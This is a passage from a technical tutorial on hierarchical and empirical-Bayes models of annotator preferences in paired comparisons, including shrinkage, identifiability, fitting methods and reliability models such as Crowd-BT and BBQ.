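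Suppose many annotators each compare A with B 40 times. Their estimated differences have a variance of 0.61, and V averages 0.11, so τ̂² is 0.61 − 0.11 = 0.50. Estimating the prior's mean and variance from the same data as the individual estimates is called empirical Bayes. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, describes it as "borrowing strength from the ensemble". The subtraction doesn't work when some annotators' estimates are infinite, so for sparse comparisons it is better to estimate τ² by maximising the likelihood or to give it its own prior.

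The formula takes a maximum because the observed variance can, by chance, be smaller than the average V. For example, if the true τ² is 0.5 and V is 0.625, then with ten annotators there is about a one in six chance that the estimate of τ² is zero. Every ω is then zero too, so partial pooling becomes complete pooling and all ten annotators receive the same estimate. Readers could easily mistake this for evidence that the annotators agree.

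An estimate of τ² that is too large has the opposite effect. It makes the weights too close to 1, so the annotators' estimates keep most of their noise. If the analyst uses the wrong τ², the expected squared error of an annotator's estimate is ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ², where ω is computed from the wrong value and the τ² in the second term is the true value. The table continues the example, where the true τ² is 0.5.

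| Value of τ² used | ω | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pooling) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Infinite (no pooling) | 1 | 0.63 |

Halving or doubling τ² raises the error by only about 10%. Raj proves more generally that small mistakes in τ² have only a second-order effect. In Raj's simulations, based on the ratings of 1,394 people, estimating τ² raised the error by about 0.2%. With that many annotators, the main worry is whether the model is right, though with ten it is reasonable to worry about τ² itself.

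One safeguard is a prior that rules out a spread of exactly zero. Carpenter uses a lognormal prior for the spread of players' abilities, and the same approach works for annotators. A full Bayesian fit also averages over the plausible values of τ² instead of choosing one.

The formulas also predict that partial pooling should reduce the expected squared error by ω·τ² relative to complete pooling, which is 0.22 in this example. Raj used a version of this formula to forecast the gain on five datasets. On four rating datasets, the forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual improvement. On MultiPref, where annotators compare two responses on a five-point scale, the forecast was an 18.0% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. Raj attributes the failure to the normal model, which doesn't suit answers of this kind. MultiPref is only one dataset, but it is the closest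 of the five to paired comparisons, and it suggests that the normal formulas poorly predict how much partial pooling will help with real comparison data.

### What the James–Stein result guarantees

The derivation of ω assumed that annotators' utilities come from a normal distribution, but shrinkage can help without that assumption. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, trace this result to Charles Stein, who showed in 1955 that when estimating three or more normal means, another method does better than using each sample mean on its own, whatever the true means are.

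James and Stein gave a simple version in 1961. Scale the k estimates y_i so that each has a sampling variance of 1, and pick any guess m in advance. The improved estimates are

m + (1 − (k − 2)/S) · (y_i − m), where S = Σ(y_i − m)²

The factor in the first bracket serves as ω. When the estimates lie far from the guess, S is large and the formula hardly moves them. If the true values come from a normal distribution centred on m, (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1 − ω, so the James–Stein formula is empirical-Bayes shrinkage with an estimated weight.

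James–Stein shrinkage towards a guess lowers the expected total squared error for every possible set of true values, even if the guess is bad or the quantities are unrelated. It requires at least three independent, normal estimates with equal and known variances, or at least four if they are shrunk towards their own average, as in partial pooling. Annotators' estimates meet these conditions only roughly, since their variances are unequal and they are far from normal when there are few choices. The case for shrinking them therefore rests more on the hierarchical model.

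Efron and Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The estimated ω was 0.21, so shrinkage moved each player's estimate about four-fifths of the way to the group's average. This cut the total squared error, which is what the guarantee covers, by a factor of 3.5, and it brought the estimates for 15 of the 18 players closer to their later results.

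Shrinkage made the other three estimates worse. One was for Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was known to be exceptional. He was batting .400, shrinkage reduced his estimate to .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season. The guarantee applies to the total error, so individual estimates can still get much worse. For a single member of a group of k, the expected squared error can be about k/4 times as large as without shrinkage.

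It's possible to work out which annotators should expect to lose. If an annotator's true utility difference is δ, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is

ω²V + (1 − ω)²(δ − μ)²

This is smaller than V, the error without shrinkage, as long as δ is within √(2τ² + V) of the population mean. With τ² = 0.5 and V = 0.625, that distance is 1.27. About 7% of annotators, people with strong and unusual preferences, are further out, and shrinkage makes their estimates worse on average. For example, someone with a true difference of 1.7 would get an average estimate of 0.87, with an expected squared error of 0.82 instead of 0.63.

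Raj found a similar pattern with ratings. For 77% of people, partial pooling predicted held-out ratings better than a separate fit for each person, and for 72% it predicted them better than a single fit for everyone. In each comparison, it did worse for the remaining people.

Efron and Morris also describe limited translation, a compromise that shrinks estimates as usual but moves none of them more than a set distance from the individual's own data. In the baseball example, a limit of 0.68 standard errors lowered the worst possible expected error for a player from 4.60 times that of the unshrunken estimate to 1.52 times, while keeping 80% of the overall reduction in error from shrinkage. Only the estimates for the top three and bottom two players differed from those under full shrinkage, and Clemente's became .351. For annotators, the limit would protect people whose unusual preferences are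 real, but it would leave more noise in estimates that are extreme only by chance.

### Why shrunken estimates hide extreme views

Shrinkage also makes annotators look more alike than they are. The annotators' own estimates have a variance of τ² + V. Multiplying their distances from the mean by ω multiplies this variance by ω², which leaves

variance of the shrunken estimates = ω²(τ² + V) = ω·τ²

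With ω = 0.44, the shrunken estimates have less than half the variance of the true differences. This reduction in variance doesn't depend on normality. Ginestet (2011), in *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology*, reviews a theorem by Louis and Ghosh showing that, in two-level hierarchical models in general, the posterior means always vary less than the true values are expected to vary under the model, unless the data leave no uncertainty about how the true values differ.

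This matters when counting annotators. Suppose an AI developer wants to know how many annotators strongly prefer response A, meaning they would choose it more than 80% of the time. That requires a utility difference above 1.39. In the running example, with normal distributions throughout and V = 0.625 for everyone, the counts would be as follows.

| | Variance | Strongly prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
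| True differences | 0.50 | 4.7% | 39% |
| Own estimates, no pooling | 1.13 | 13% | 43% |
| Shrunken estimates | 0.22 | 0.6% | 34% |

The unshrunken estimates put almost three times too many people in the extreme group, because noise pushes some moderate annotators past the cutoff. The shrunken estimates leave out almost everyone who belongs there. Frey and Cressie (2003) note in *Some results on constrained Bayes estimators* that posterior means typically give biased estimates of nonlinear summaries of a group, such as the number of people above a cutoff.

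*Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport* (Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen, 2025) quotes the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who complained in 1940 that colleagues were making this mistake by treating the distribution of corrected measurements as an improved picture of the true distribution. He pointed out that the corrected values are as far off in one direction as the raw values are in the other. The same is true here, since the raw variance is 2.25 times the true variance, and the true variance is 2.25 times the shrunken variance.

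Jaffe and colleagues also give a modern example from a marketing experiment, in which they estimated how much promotional emails changed the log-odds that customers in different segments would visit a website. The shrunken estimates were positive for almost every segment, but the estimated distribution of the true effects implied that the emails had reduced visits in a sizeable fraction of segments. A developer who looked at a histogram of shrunken utilities could similarly miss a minority of annotators who disagree with the rest.

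The usual correction, constrained empirical Bayes, picks the estimates with the lowest expected squared error among those whose mean and variance match the population's. When V is the same for everyone, this amounts to using the square root of the weight:

corrected estimate = μ + √ω · (y − μ)

The variance is then ω(τ² + V) = τ², as it should be. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (2023) applies the same formula to estimates for individual stores and products, using each estimate's standard error. For the annotator with 8 choices of A out of 10, √ω is 0.67 and the corrected estimate is 0.99, between the shrunken 0.73 and the original 1.39. When some annotators' own estimates are infinite, the analyst can stretch the exact posterior means away from their average by a common factor until their variance is right.

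The correction makes individual estimates less accurate. In the example, the expected squared error rises from 0.28 to 0.33, still well below the 0.63 without pooling. Jaffe and colleagues prove that this error is never more than double the minimum. Matching the variance also doesn't guarantee that the distribution of estimates has the right shape. If annotators fall into two camps, the corrected estimates may still fail to separate them. Jaffe and colleagues study a stronger correction that matches the whole estimated distribution, and in the email data it separated the segments into two groups. But it requires an estimate of that distribution, which is hard to get from noisy data.

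If the analyst only needs to count the annotators above the cutoff, they can add up the posterior probabilities of being above it, without assigning each annotator a corrected number. Ginestet also covers this method. The annotator with 8 choices out of 10 has about an 11% chance of a true difference above 1.39, so they add 0.11 to the count. Across the population in the example, these probabilities average 4.7%, the correct share.

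Deciding whether a particular annotator is above the cutoff is a different problem. Ghosh (1992), in *Constrained Bayes Estimation With Applications*, proposed the variance-matching correction partly to identify which members of a group lie above or below a threshold. In Ginestet's simulations, though, ordinary posterior means were close to optimal for this when false positives and false negatives counted equally. On data about infections in British hospitals, both the corrected estimates and the ordinary posterior means flagged more hospitals as high-risk than the optimal rule did.

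## What the data can identify, and how the model is fitted

Partial pooling requires an estimate of how much annotators differ. Some datasets, however large, contain no information about this variation, and some common fitting methods badly underestimate it even when the data are informative.

### One comparison each is not enough

Suppose half the annotators choose A over B with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. If everyone makes one comparison, A gets 60% of the choices. A population in which everybody chooses A with probability 0.6 gives the same result, so one comparison per annotator can't distinguish the two populations, even with a million annotators.

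A second, independent comparison by the same annotators can distinguish the mixed population from the uniform one. The chance that an annotator chooses A both times is (0.9² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.45 in the mixed population and 0.6² = 0.36 in the uniform population.

| | Mixed population | Uniform population |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 45% | 36% |
| One of each | 30% | 48% |
| B both times | 25% | 16% |

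The difference between 0.45 and 0.36 is the variance of the choice probability across annotators, 0.09. It is also the covariance between a person's two answers, if A counts as 1 and B as 0. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that this covariance measures the lasting disagreement in a population whatever the distribution of tastes, and that single anonymous answers reveal only the average. In the mixed population, answers from two different annotators disagree 48% of the time, and two answers from the same annotator disagree 30% of the time. Half of that gap is again the variance, 0.09.

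Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeated answers for a small subset of the data and single answers for the rest. If the average is already known to be 60% from single answers, two answers from each of 100 annotators are enough to estimate the variance of 0.09 with a standard error of about 0.02. The paper's guarantee, which has to hold for every possible population, requires much more data, about 880 repeated pairs and 3,500 single answers, to keep the error below 0.05 with 95% confidence.

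The theorem assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent, given that person's tastes. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, which makes lasting disagreement look larger than it is. Leaving time between repeats should reduce this bias.

Forced choices can also hide people who have no preference. If each annotator answers once and A and B each get half of the answers, the annotators may be firmly split, all inconsistent, or all guessing because they don't care. Repeating the question identifies a firm split, but telling inconsistency from indifference requires a "no preference" option like the one in the Vienna study.

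Single answers don't even reveal the average utility. The average utility difference is 0.67 in the mixed population and 0.41 in the uniform one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows more generally that the average reward across users can't be learned from anonymous preferences.

Two answers per person identify the variance of the choice probability but not the shape of its distribution. A smooth spread of choice probabilities with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.09 would produce the same 45%, 30% and 25% as the two equal groups. A third answer from each person barely separates them. The chance of choosing A all three times is 37.8% with the two groups and 36.8% with a beta distribution that has the same mean and variance. Deciding between latent classes and a continuous distribution therefore takes many comparisons per person.

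### Do annotators have to rank three items?

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) seem to contradict this in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. They state that pairwise preferences can't identify the distribution of annotators' tastes from finite data and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. They credit the result to "Qin et al.", but the paper they cite is *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025).

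A simple example proves the negative half of the result. Suppose half the annotators have a coefficient of 2 on brevity and the other half have −2. In any comparison, the first group's preference for the briefer response exactly balances the second group's preference against it, so the briefer response gets 50% of the choices, just as it would if every annotator were indifferent to brevity.

The proof covers one comparison per annotator. Chidambaram and colleagues sometimes state the conclusion more broadly, for any finite number of comparisons per user, but a second comparison is enough to distinguish a group with opposing preferences from an indifferent one. If the two responses differ by one unit of brevity, annotators with coefficients of 2 and −2 give the same answer twice 79% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent annotators.

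The algebra shows what the second comparison adds. For an annotator with coefficient b and a pair that differs by x units of brevity, the probability of choosing the briefer response is

P = 1/2 + bx/4 − (bx)³/48 + …

with only odd powers of b after the constant. Averaging over annotators who answer once therefore gives information about the means of b and b³ but not about the mean of b², which is needed for the variance. When the same person makes two such comparisons, the product of (P − 1/2) for the two begins with b²x²/16, so the covariance of their answers supplies the missing term.

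Asking each annotator to pick the best of three responses works for a similar reason. If the responses are one unit of brevity apart, both groups tend to choose one of the extremes, and only 12% of annotators choose the middle response, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. Cattelan describes a choice among n options as n − 1 comparisons between the chosen option and the others, so a choice among three gives two linked comparisons by the same person.

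The positive half of the result comes from a 2012 theorem by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari, which Chidambaram and colleagues restate. With unlimited annotators and one choice each, the data determine the full distribution of coefficients if:

- utilities are linear in known features and choices follow the logit model
- each choice is among at least three options
- the features vary freely in every direction around zero
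- annotators' coefficients are independent of the features they see
- the distribution's tails are not too heavy, which is true of the normal distribution.

These conditions are sufficient, but the theorem does not show that a third option is necessary when annotators answer more than once. Chidambaram and colleagues also note that enough varied binary comparisons can determine one person's coefficients exactly, though the number required grows with the number of features. Estimating the population's distribution does not require determining each person's coefficients exactly.

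The same paper tests the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who make one choice each. Switching from two options to three raised the best model's accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposite personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other. For the third personality, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Training on the true personality labels, with plenty of data, gave 71% to 77%, so a single choice among three options left most of the gap between learning from choices and learning from true labels. The experiment didn't include the obvious alternative, two binary comparisons per user.

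A fitted model can hide all of these problems. A program that assumes normally distributed coefficients may return an estimate of their variance even when each annotator answered only once. The estimate comes from how the choice share flattens as x grows, which is informative about the variance only if the coefficients are normal and their mean isn't zero.

### Differences, covariances and scale

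Even with unlimited repeats, comparisons don't determine the whole covariance matrix Σ of the annotators' departures. If an annotator's utilities for all items rise by the same amount, none of their choices change, so that amount can vary between annotators in any way without affecting the data. Cattelan gives two covariance matrices that fit equally well:

| | First matrix | Second matrix |
|---|---|---|
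| Variances of items 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.75, 1.5, 1.25 |
| Covariance of items 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Covariance of items 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance of items 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.375 |

In both matrices, the difference in utility between any two items has a variance of 2. For items 2 and 3, for example, the second matrix gives 1.5 + 1.25 − 2 · 0.375 = 2. The matrices differ only by convention, even though tastes for items 2 and 3 look unrelated in the first and have a correlation of 0.27 in the second. With six items, Σ has 21 distinct entries, but the data determine only 15 combinations of them. It's therefore safer to report the variances and covariances of utility differences than the entries of Σ.

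The scale of the utilities is also arbitrary in Thurstone's model. Doubling every utility and the standard deviation of the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged. In Cattelan's fit to the Vienna data, for example, London leads Stockholm by 1.35 with a noise variance of 0.18 in one version, and by 1.43 with a noise variance of 0.20 in an equivalent version. The Bradley–Terry model avoids the ambiguity by fixing the size of the noise, which then serves as the unit for utilities. A consistent annotator with mild preferences and an erratic annotator with strong ones can therefore look identical. Models with a separate reliability parameter add assumptions intended to distinguish them.

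### Collecting data that can answer the question

The most important requirement is an identifier that stays the same across an annotator's sessions. It can be a random code, but without it nobody can link one person's choices to each other. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about annotators can improve the trained model.

Comparisons also have to connect the items. Cattelan points out that two studies of beverages can share a scale only if at least one drink appears in both. This problem arises constantly with chatbot responses, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so no comparison connects responses to different prompts. Features such as brevity can connect them, provided that the features vary separately. If every brief response is also informal, we can't tell from the data whether an annotator dislikes brevity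 or informality.

All annotators should also answer a small set of common questions, so that their answers can be compared directly. If two people answer entirely different questions, any difference between their answers could come from the questions. The remaining questions should be assigned at random, because the theorem of Fox and colleagues requires tastes to be independent of the options shown. Letting annotators write their own prompts can break this condition, for example if people who like brief answers mostly ask simple factual questions.

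The remaining decision is whether to recruit more people or ask each person for more comparisons. The table compares ways to divide 1,000 comparisons of a single pair among annotators, using the normal approximation from the previous section. In this example, the between-annotator variance τ² is 0.5 and choices are close to even, so the estimate from one annotator's n comparisons has a sampling variance of about 4/n.

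| Annotators | Comparisons each | Standard error of the mean difference | Standard error of τ² | Shrinkage weight ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 125 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.93 |

More people give a better estimate of the population mean, as long as each makes at least two comparisons. The best number of comparisons per person for estimating τ² is about 4/τ², which is 8 when τ² is 0.5 and 40 when it is 0.1. More comparisons per person are useful mainly for estimating individual annotators' utilities. The approximation is rough at two comparisons each, but it shows that the data provide little information about the population when a handful of contractors make most of the comparisons.

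### The integral over annotators

If the analyst knew each annotator's departures, the likelihood would be a product of Bradley–Terry probabilities. Since nobody knows them, the likelihood of annotator a's choices is an average over all the departures the annotator might have:

L_a = ∫ [∏ P(each choice | μ + d)] · φ(d; Σ) dd

Here φ is the multivariate normal density with covariance Σ. The full likelihood is the product of L_a over annotators, and fitting the model means finding the μ and Σ that maximise it. The integral has no closed form, so fitting methods either approximate or avoid it.

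| Method | Cost | Main bias | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrature | Exponential in the number of random effects | Little, with enough points | GLMMadaptive; lme4 for a single random effect |
| Laplace | Low | τ² too small when annotators have few comparisons | lme4, glmmTMB |
| Penalized quasi-likelihood | Low | τ² far too small when annotators have few comparisons | MASS |
| Simulated likelihood | Moderate to high | Small, with enough draws | mlogit, Biogeme |
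| Pairwise likelihood | Moderate | Variances somewhat too large in small samples | Usually custom code |
| MCMC | High | None if it has converged | Stan, brms, bpcs |
| Variational | Moderate, even for very large data | Uncertainty too small | Pyro, NumPyro, Stan |

The general-purpose regression packages in the table take data with one row per comparison. The outcome is 1 if the annotator chose the first item, and each item has a column containing 1 if it came first, −1 if it came second and 0 otherwise. Dropping the intercept and one item's column sets that item's utility to zero. Each remaining column gets a fixed coefficient and one that varies by annotator. The estimated covariance matrix then describes differences from the dropped item, which the data can determine.

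Quadrature replaces the integral with a weighted sum over a few well-chosen points. In the earlier example, an annotator chose A in 8 of 10 comparisons, the population mean was 0.2 and τ² was 0.5. Three-point quadrature uses utility differences of −1.02, 0.2 and 1.42, at which the chance of this result is 0.06%, 7.6% and 30.2% respectively. With weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, the weighted sum is 10.1%. Five points give 10.7%, and the exact answer is 10.8%.

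This works well for one or two random effects. The Vienna data need five, one for each university except the reference, so a grid with five points in each direction has 5⁵ = 3,125 points. For 303 students, that is nearly 950,000 evaluations each time the optimiser tries new values of μ and Σ. With 20 items, the grid would have about 19 trillion points per annotator.

The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the integrand and replaces it with a normal curve of the same height and curvature. It needs one small optimisation per annotator, however many random effects there are. For the annotator with 8 choices out of 10, it is very accurate, giving 10.76% when the exact value is 10.83%. Penalized quasi-likelihood goes further by replacing the choices with approximately normal outcomes, then repeatedly fitting an ordinary linear model with random effects.

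The Laplace approximation and penalized quasi-likelihood can both badly underestimate τ² when each annotator makes few comparisons. Suppose the mean utility difference is zero, τ² is 4, and an unlimited number of annotators compare A with B twice each. Then 70% of them give the same answer both times. Fitting the exact likelihood to these data gives a τ² of 4, while the Laplace approximation gives 2.4 and penalized quasi-likelihood gives about 1.0. More annotators don't help, because the error comes from having only two comparisons per person. An estimate of 1.0 would pull annotators' estimated utilities much too close to the population mean. Cattelan also warns that penalized quasi-likelihood performs poorly on binary data. The R package BradleyTerry2 uses it, though for random effects on items rather than annotators.

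In Thurstone's model, the impressions and noise are both normal, so the probability of one person's full set of answers is a multivariate normal probability with one dimension per comparison. The Vienna data would require 303 integrals of dimension 15. Cattelan reports that one deterministic approximation is available only up to 20 dimensions, where it is already very slow. Economists usually estimate such probabilities by simulation, averaging over random draws. Simulation also works for mixed logit, where the program draws coefficients and averages the choice probabilities.

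### Pairwise likelihood and Cattelan's simulations

Cattelan explores a cheaper approach, pairwise likelihood. Instead of the probability of all of someone's answers together, it multiplies the probabilities of every two answers:

L_pair = ∏ P(answer to one comparison and answer to another)

with the product running over all pairs of comparisons made by the same annotator. Fifteen comparisons form 105 such pairs, and each requires only a two-dimensional normal probability. Little is lost in principle, because the covariance of two answers by the same person is what reveals how annotators vary. As the number of annotators grows, the estimates approach the true values. But the product counts each answer many times, so the usual standard errors and likelihood-ratio tests don't apply. A corrected formula, which uses the variation of the slopes across annotators, gives valid standard errors.

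Cattelan compared this method with maximum likelihood and with an older approach, limited-information estimation. The older method estimates the share of wins in each pair and the correlation between every two comparisons, then finds the model parameters that best reproduce both. The simulated data had 100 annotators, who each judged all six pairs of four items, few enough items for maximum likelihood to be feasible.

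In the first setting, Cattelan fixed the variances of the impressions and the noise at 1 and estimated only means and correlations. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, the three methods performed about equally well. The true correlations were 0.6 to 0.8, and their estimates had standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.20.

The second setting also required estimating how much annotators varied, which was harder. The table gives the average estimate for some parameters, with the standard deviation across simulations in brackets.

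| | True value | Maximum likelihood | Limited information | Pairwise likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mean difference | 1 | 1.00 (0.31) | 1.07 (0.47) | 1.03 (0.33) |
| Smallest variance | 1.5 | 1.53 (0.81) | 2.06 (1.64) | 1.70 (0.95) |
| Largest variance | 4 | 3.98 (1.75) | 5.34 (4.48) | 4.45 (2.15) |
| Largest covariance | 2.5 | 2.49 (1.09) | 3.35 (2.77) | 2.77 (1.33) |

Maximum likelihood did best, although the optimiser sometimes stopped at a point that wasn't a maximum. Pairwise likelihood came fairly close. Limited-information estimation overestimated the variances, mostly because a few simulated datasets gave huge values. Its average estimates were off by up to 44% and its medians by up to 15%, compared with 16% and 4% for pairwise likelihood. With both methods, nominal 95% confidence intervals for the variances and covariances contained the true value only 91% to 94% of the time.

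Even with maximum likelihood, estimates of a variance of 4 had a standard deviation of 1.75, although the model was correct and all 100 annotators had judged every pair. Estimates of between-annotator variance must be even less certain when the data are sparser and the model is only roughly right. The simulations don't cover annotators who skip comparisons, and Cattelan expects such gaps to cause problems, particularly for limited-information estimation.

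### MCMC and methods for large datasets

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the integral by treating each annotator's departures as unknowns alongside μ and Σ. It draws thousands of sets of values for these unknowns from the posterior distribution. Averaging an annotator's utilities over the draws gives the partially pooled estimate, which accounts for uncertainty about τ². The main drawback is the number of unknowns, which would be about 18,000 for Community Alignment, with 3,603 annotators and five feature coefficients each.

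MCMC can also fail to explore the region where τ is close to zero properly, because every departure must be close to zero there and the sampler has to take tiny steps. The standard remedy is to write each departure as τ · z, where z has a standard normal distribution, and to sample z instead. This works best when each annotator has made few comparisons. Running several chains from different starting points and checking that they agree catches many failures.

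For millions of comparisons, variational methods are often more practical. They approximate the posterior with a simple distribution, such as a separate normal curve for each unknown, and adjust the means and spreads to match the true posterior as closely as possible. Each step can use a small random batch of annotators. The simple distribution usually ignores correlations between unknowns, so it often understates uncertainty. For example, an annotator whose liking for A is uncertain may appear to have a firm preference.

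A still simpler option is to fit the whole model by stochastic gradient descent, adding the penalty Σd²/(2τ²) on the departures to the loss. This gives the posterior mode for a fixed τ². The method fails if τ is also learned by maximising the joint density of τ and the departures. When all N departures are zero, that density contains a factor of 1/τ^N, which grows without limit as τ shrinks. The optimiser can then drive τ to zero and erase all differences between annotators. The analyst should choose τ by its performance on held-out comparisons or estimate it with one of the methods above.

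Latent-class models need no integral because the likelihood is averaged over a few classes. The usual algorithm, expectation–maximisation, alternates between computing each annotator's class probabilities and refitting each class with annotators weighted by those probabilities. Some models of annotator reliability also have closed-form updates. The result can depend on the starting point, so it's worth running the algorithm from several.

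### Checking the fit

Bayesian fits need a prior for τ, and a very wide prior favors large values, which imply strong disagreement among annotators. If τ is 10 and the average annotator is indifferent between A and B, about 83% of annotators would each choose the same option more than 90% of the time. A half-normal prior with a scale of 1 or 2 allows strong disagreement without assuming it. With only ten or twenty annotators, it's sensible to fit the model under two different priors and see whether the conclusions change.

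A posterior predictive check simulates new choices from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. It should use a feature of the data that the model could get wrong. A's overall share is a poor test, because even complete pooling reproduces it. The spread of individual annotators' shares is a better one. In the earlier example, six of the ten annotators choose A 90% of the time and four choose it 10% of the time. The fitted normal distribution implies that about 30% of annotators choose A between 30% and 70% of the time, but none of them does. The check would reveal this mismatch if each annotator made enough comparisons.

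The usual chi-square test of fit is unreliable here because most possible sets of answers never occur in the data. With 15 comparisons and two possible answers to each, there are 32,768 possible sets, and the Vienna study had only 303 students. Cattelan describes alternatives that compare only the observed and predicted frequencies of single answers and pairs of answers. They assume that everyone made every comparison, but 91 of the Vienna students overlooked the question about Paris and Milan.

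Intransitive choices, where an annotator chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, are worth checking for separately. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such a cycle in either direction happens by chance 25% of the time when the three utilities are equal, and 13% of the time when A is one unit above B and B is one unit above C. Only more cycles than the model predicts suggest a problem. One possible cause is that people attend to different qualities in different comparisons, such as accuracy in one and tone in another. Cattelan discusses an extension by Tsai and Böckenholt that gives each annotator additional effects for particular pairs.

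Pooled choice shares can look inconsistent even when each annotator's probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, if a person is at least 50% likely to choose A over B and at least 50% likely to choose B over C, their probability of choosing A over C is at least as high as the larger of those two probabilities. In the earlier example with one divisive item, A got 52% of the choices against B, and B got 73% against C, but A got only 64% against C. This pattern can be a sign that annotators differ.

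The final check is prediction on held-out comparisons, and the choice of which to hold out determines which part of the model is tested. Holding out some comparisons from every annotator tests the individual estimates. On this test, partial pooling should predict better than either complete pooling or no pooling. Related comparisons, such as those from the same conversation, should either all be held out or all be used for fitting, or the test will be too easy.

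Holding out whole annotators tests predictions about new people. The forecast for a new person should be the population's choice share, averaged over the fitted distribution. Complete pooling predicts the same share, so a hierarchical model that does no better on new annotators hasn't necessarily failed. Predicting a new annotator's later choices from their first few is a more informative test, because only the hierarchical model can revise its forecast after each choice.

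## Telling unreliable annotators from annotators who disagree

The models so far attribute unusual choices to unusual tastes and assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Much of the work on paid online annotators instead assumes that everyone shares one set of utilities and that annotators differ only in how reliably they report it. This assumption is reasonable when some annotators are careless, but it also makes people with different tastes look careless or even malicious.

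### One shared set of utilities

The simplest reliability model puts a multiplier on the utility differences:

P(a chooses i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_a · (u_i − u_j)))

All annotators share the same utilities, so the utilities have no annotator subscript. The reliability parameter β_a measures how closely annotator a's choices follow these utilities. A β of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a β of 0 makes each choice random with equal odds, and a negative β means the annotator tends to choose the item with lower utility. Many versions allow only positive values. Doubling every β and halving every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so analysts usually set the typical β to 1.

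Crowd-BT, a widely used alternative, comes from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*. It mixes the Bradley–Terry probability with its reverse:

P(a chooses i over j) = η_a · P(i over j) + (1 − η_a) · P(j over i)

Here η_a is the probability that annotator a agrees with the true preference. A perfect annotator has an η of 1, and a spammer, who answers at random, has an η of 0.5, so the spammer's votes contribute only a constant factor to the likelihood. Chen and colleagues call an annotator with an η near 0 malicious or poorly informed, and their model reverses that annotator's votes. They present this as an advantage over models that describe quality by the amount of noise, which can't distinguish random votes from reversed ones.

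In a more recent model called BBQ, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, replace the reverse with a coin flip:

P(a chooses i over j) = q_a · P(i over j) + (1 − q_a) / 2

In BBQ, annotator a judges properly with probability q_a and otherwise guesses. This is equivalent to Crowd-BT with q_a = 2η_a − 1 and η_a restricted to at least 0.5. BBQ can therefore ignore an annotator but can't reverse their votes.

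The multiplier and the mixtures describe different kinds of unreliability. The table shows how often an annotator chooses the better item.

| Utility difference | Fully reliable | Multiplier, β = 0.5 | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 (or q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 64% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 79% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% | 80% |

An annotator with a low β has trouble with close comparisons but gets easy ones right. The mixture models allow for answers that are wrong however easy the question is, as happens when someone clicks without reading.

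### Annotators with few comparisons

Reliability, like utility, is hard to estimate from a few choices. Suppose an annotator judges three pairs where one item is far better, and picks the worse one each time. The maximum-likelihood estimate of η is 0, so Crowd-BT would reverse all of this annotator's choices because of three answers.

A hierarchical prior on reliability prevents this. The prior is usually a beta distribution for η or q, and a normal distribution on ln β for a positive β. If η has a Beta(8, 2) prior, with a mean of 0.8, an annotator who gets three out of three answers wrong has an estimated η of 8/13, or 0.62, and one who gets thirty out of thirty wrong has an estimate of 8/40, or 0.20. As with utilities, the analyst can estimate the prior from all the annotators' choices.

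The best comparison of pooling strategies for reliability used categorical labels, not paired comparisons. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) fitted six models to four datasets of language annotations. The models included a pooled one with the same error rates for everyone, an unpooled one with separate error rates for each annotator, and a hierarchical version of the unpooled model. On 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the pooled model recovered the correct label 89% of the time, the unpooled model 92% and the hierarchical model 93%. On the smallest dataset, the unpooled model predicted held-out labels worse than the pooled one because it overfitted, and the hierarchical model predicted them better than both.

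On data from an online game, however, the unpooled model was more accurate than the hierarchical one (94% versus 89%). A few skilled players had produced most of the labels, and many weaker players had produced the rest. Paun and colleagues suggest that a single bell-shaped prior didn't suit a population with two groups, and that a prior with several peaks might work better.

### Results with noisy raters

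BBQ gives each q a Beta(10, 2) prior. The analyst fixes this prior in advance, so it steadies the estimates without being hierarchical in the full sense. Fitting uses expectation–maximisation, with closed-form formulas for both steps. The first computes the probability γ that each choice was a real judgment:

γ = q · P / (q · P + (1 − q)/2)

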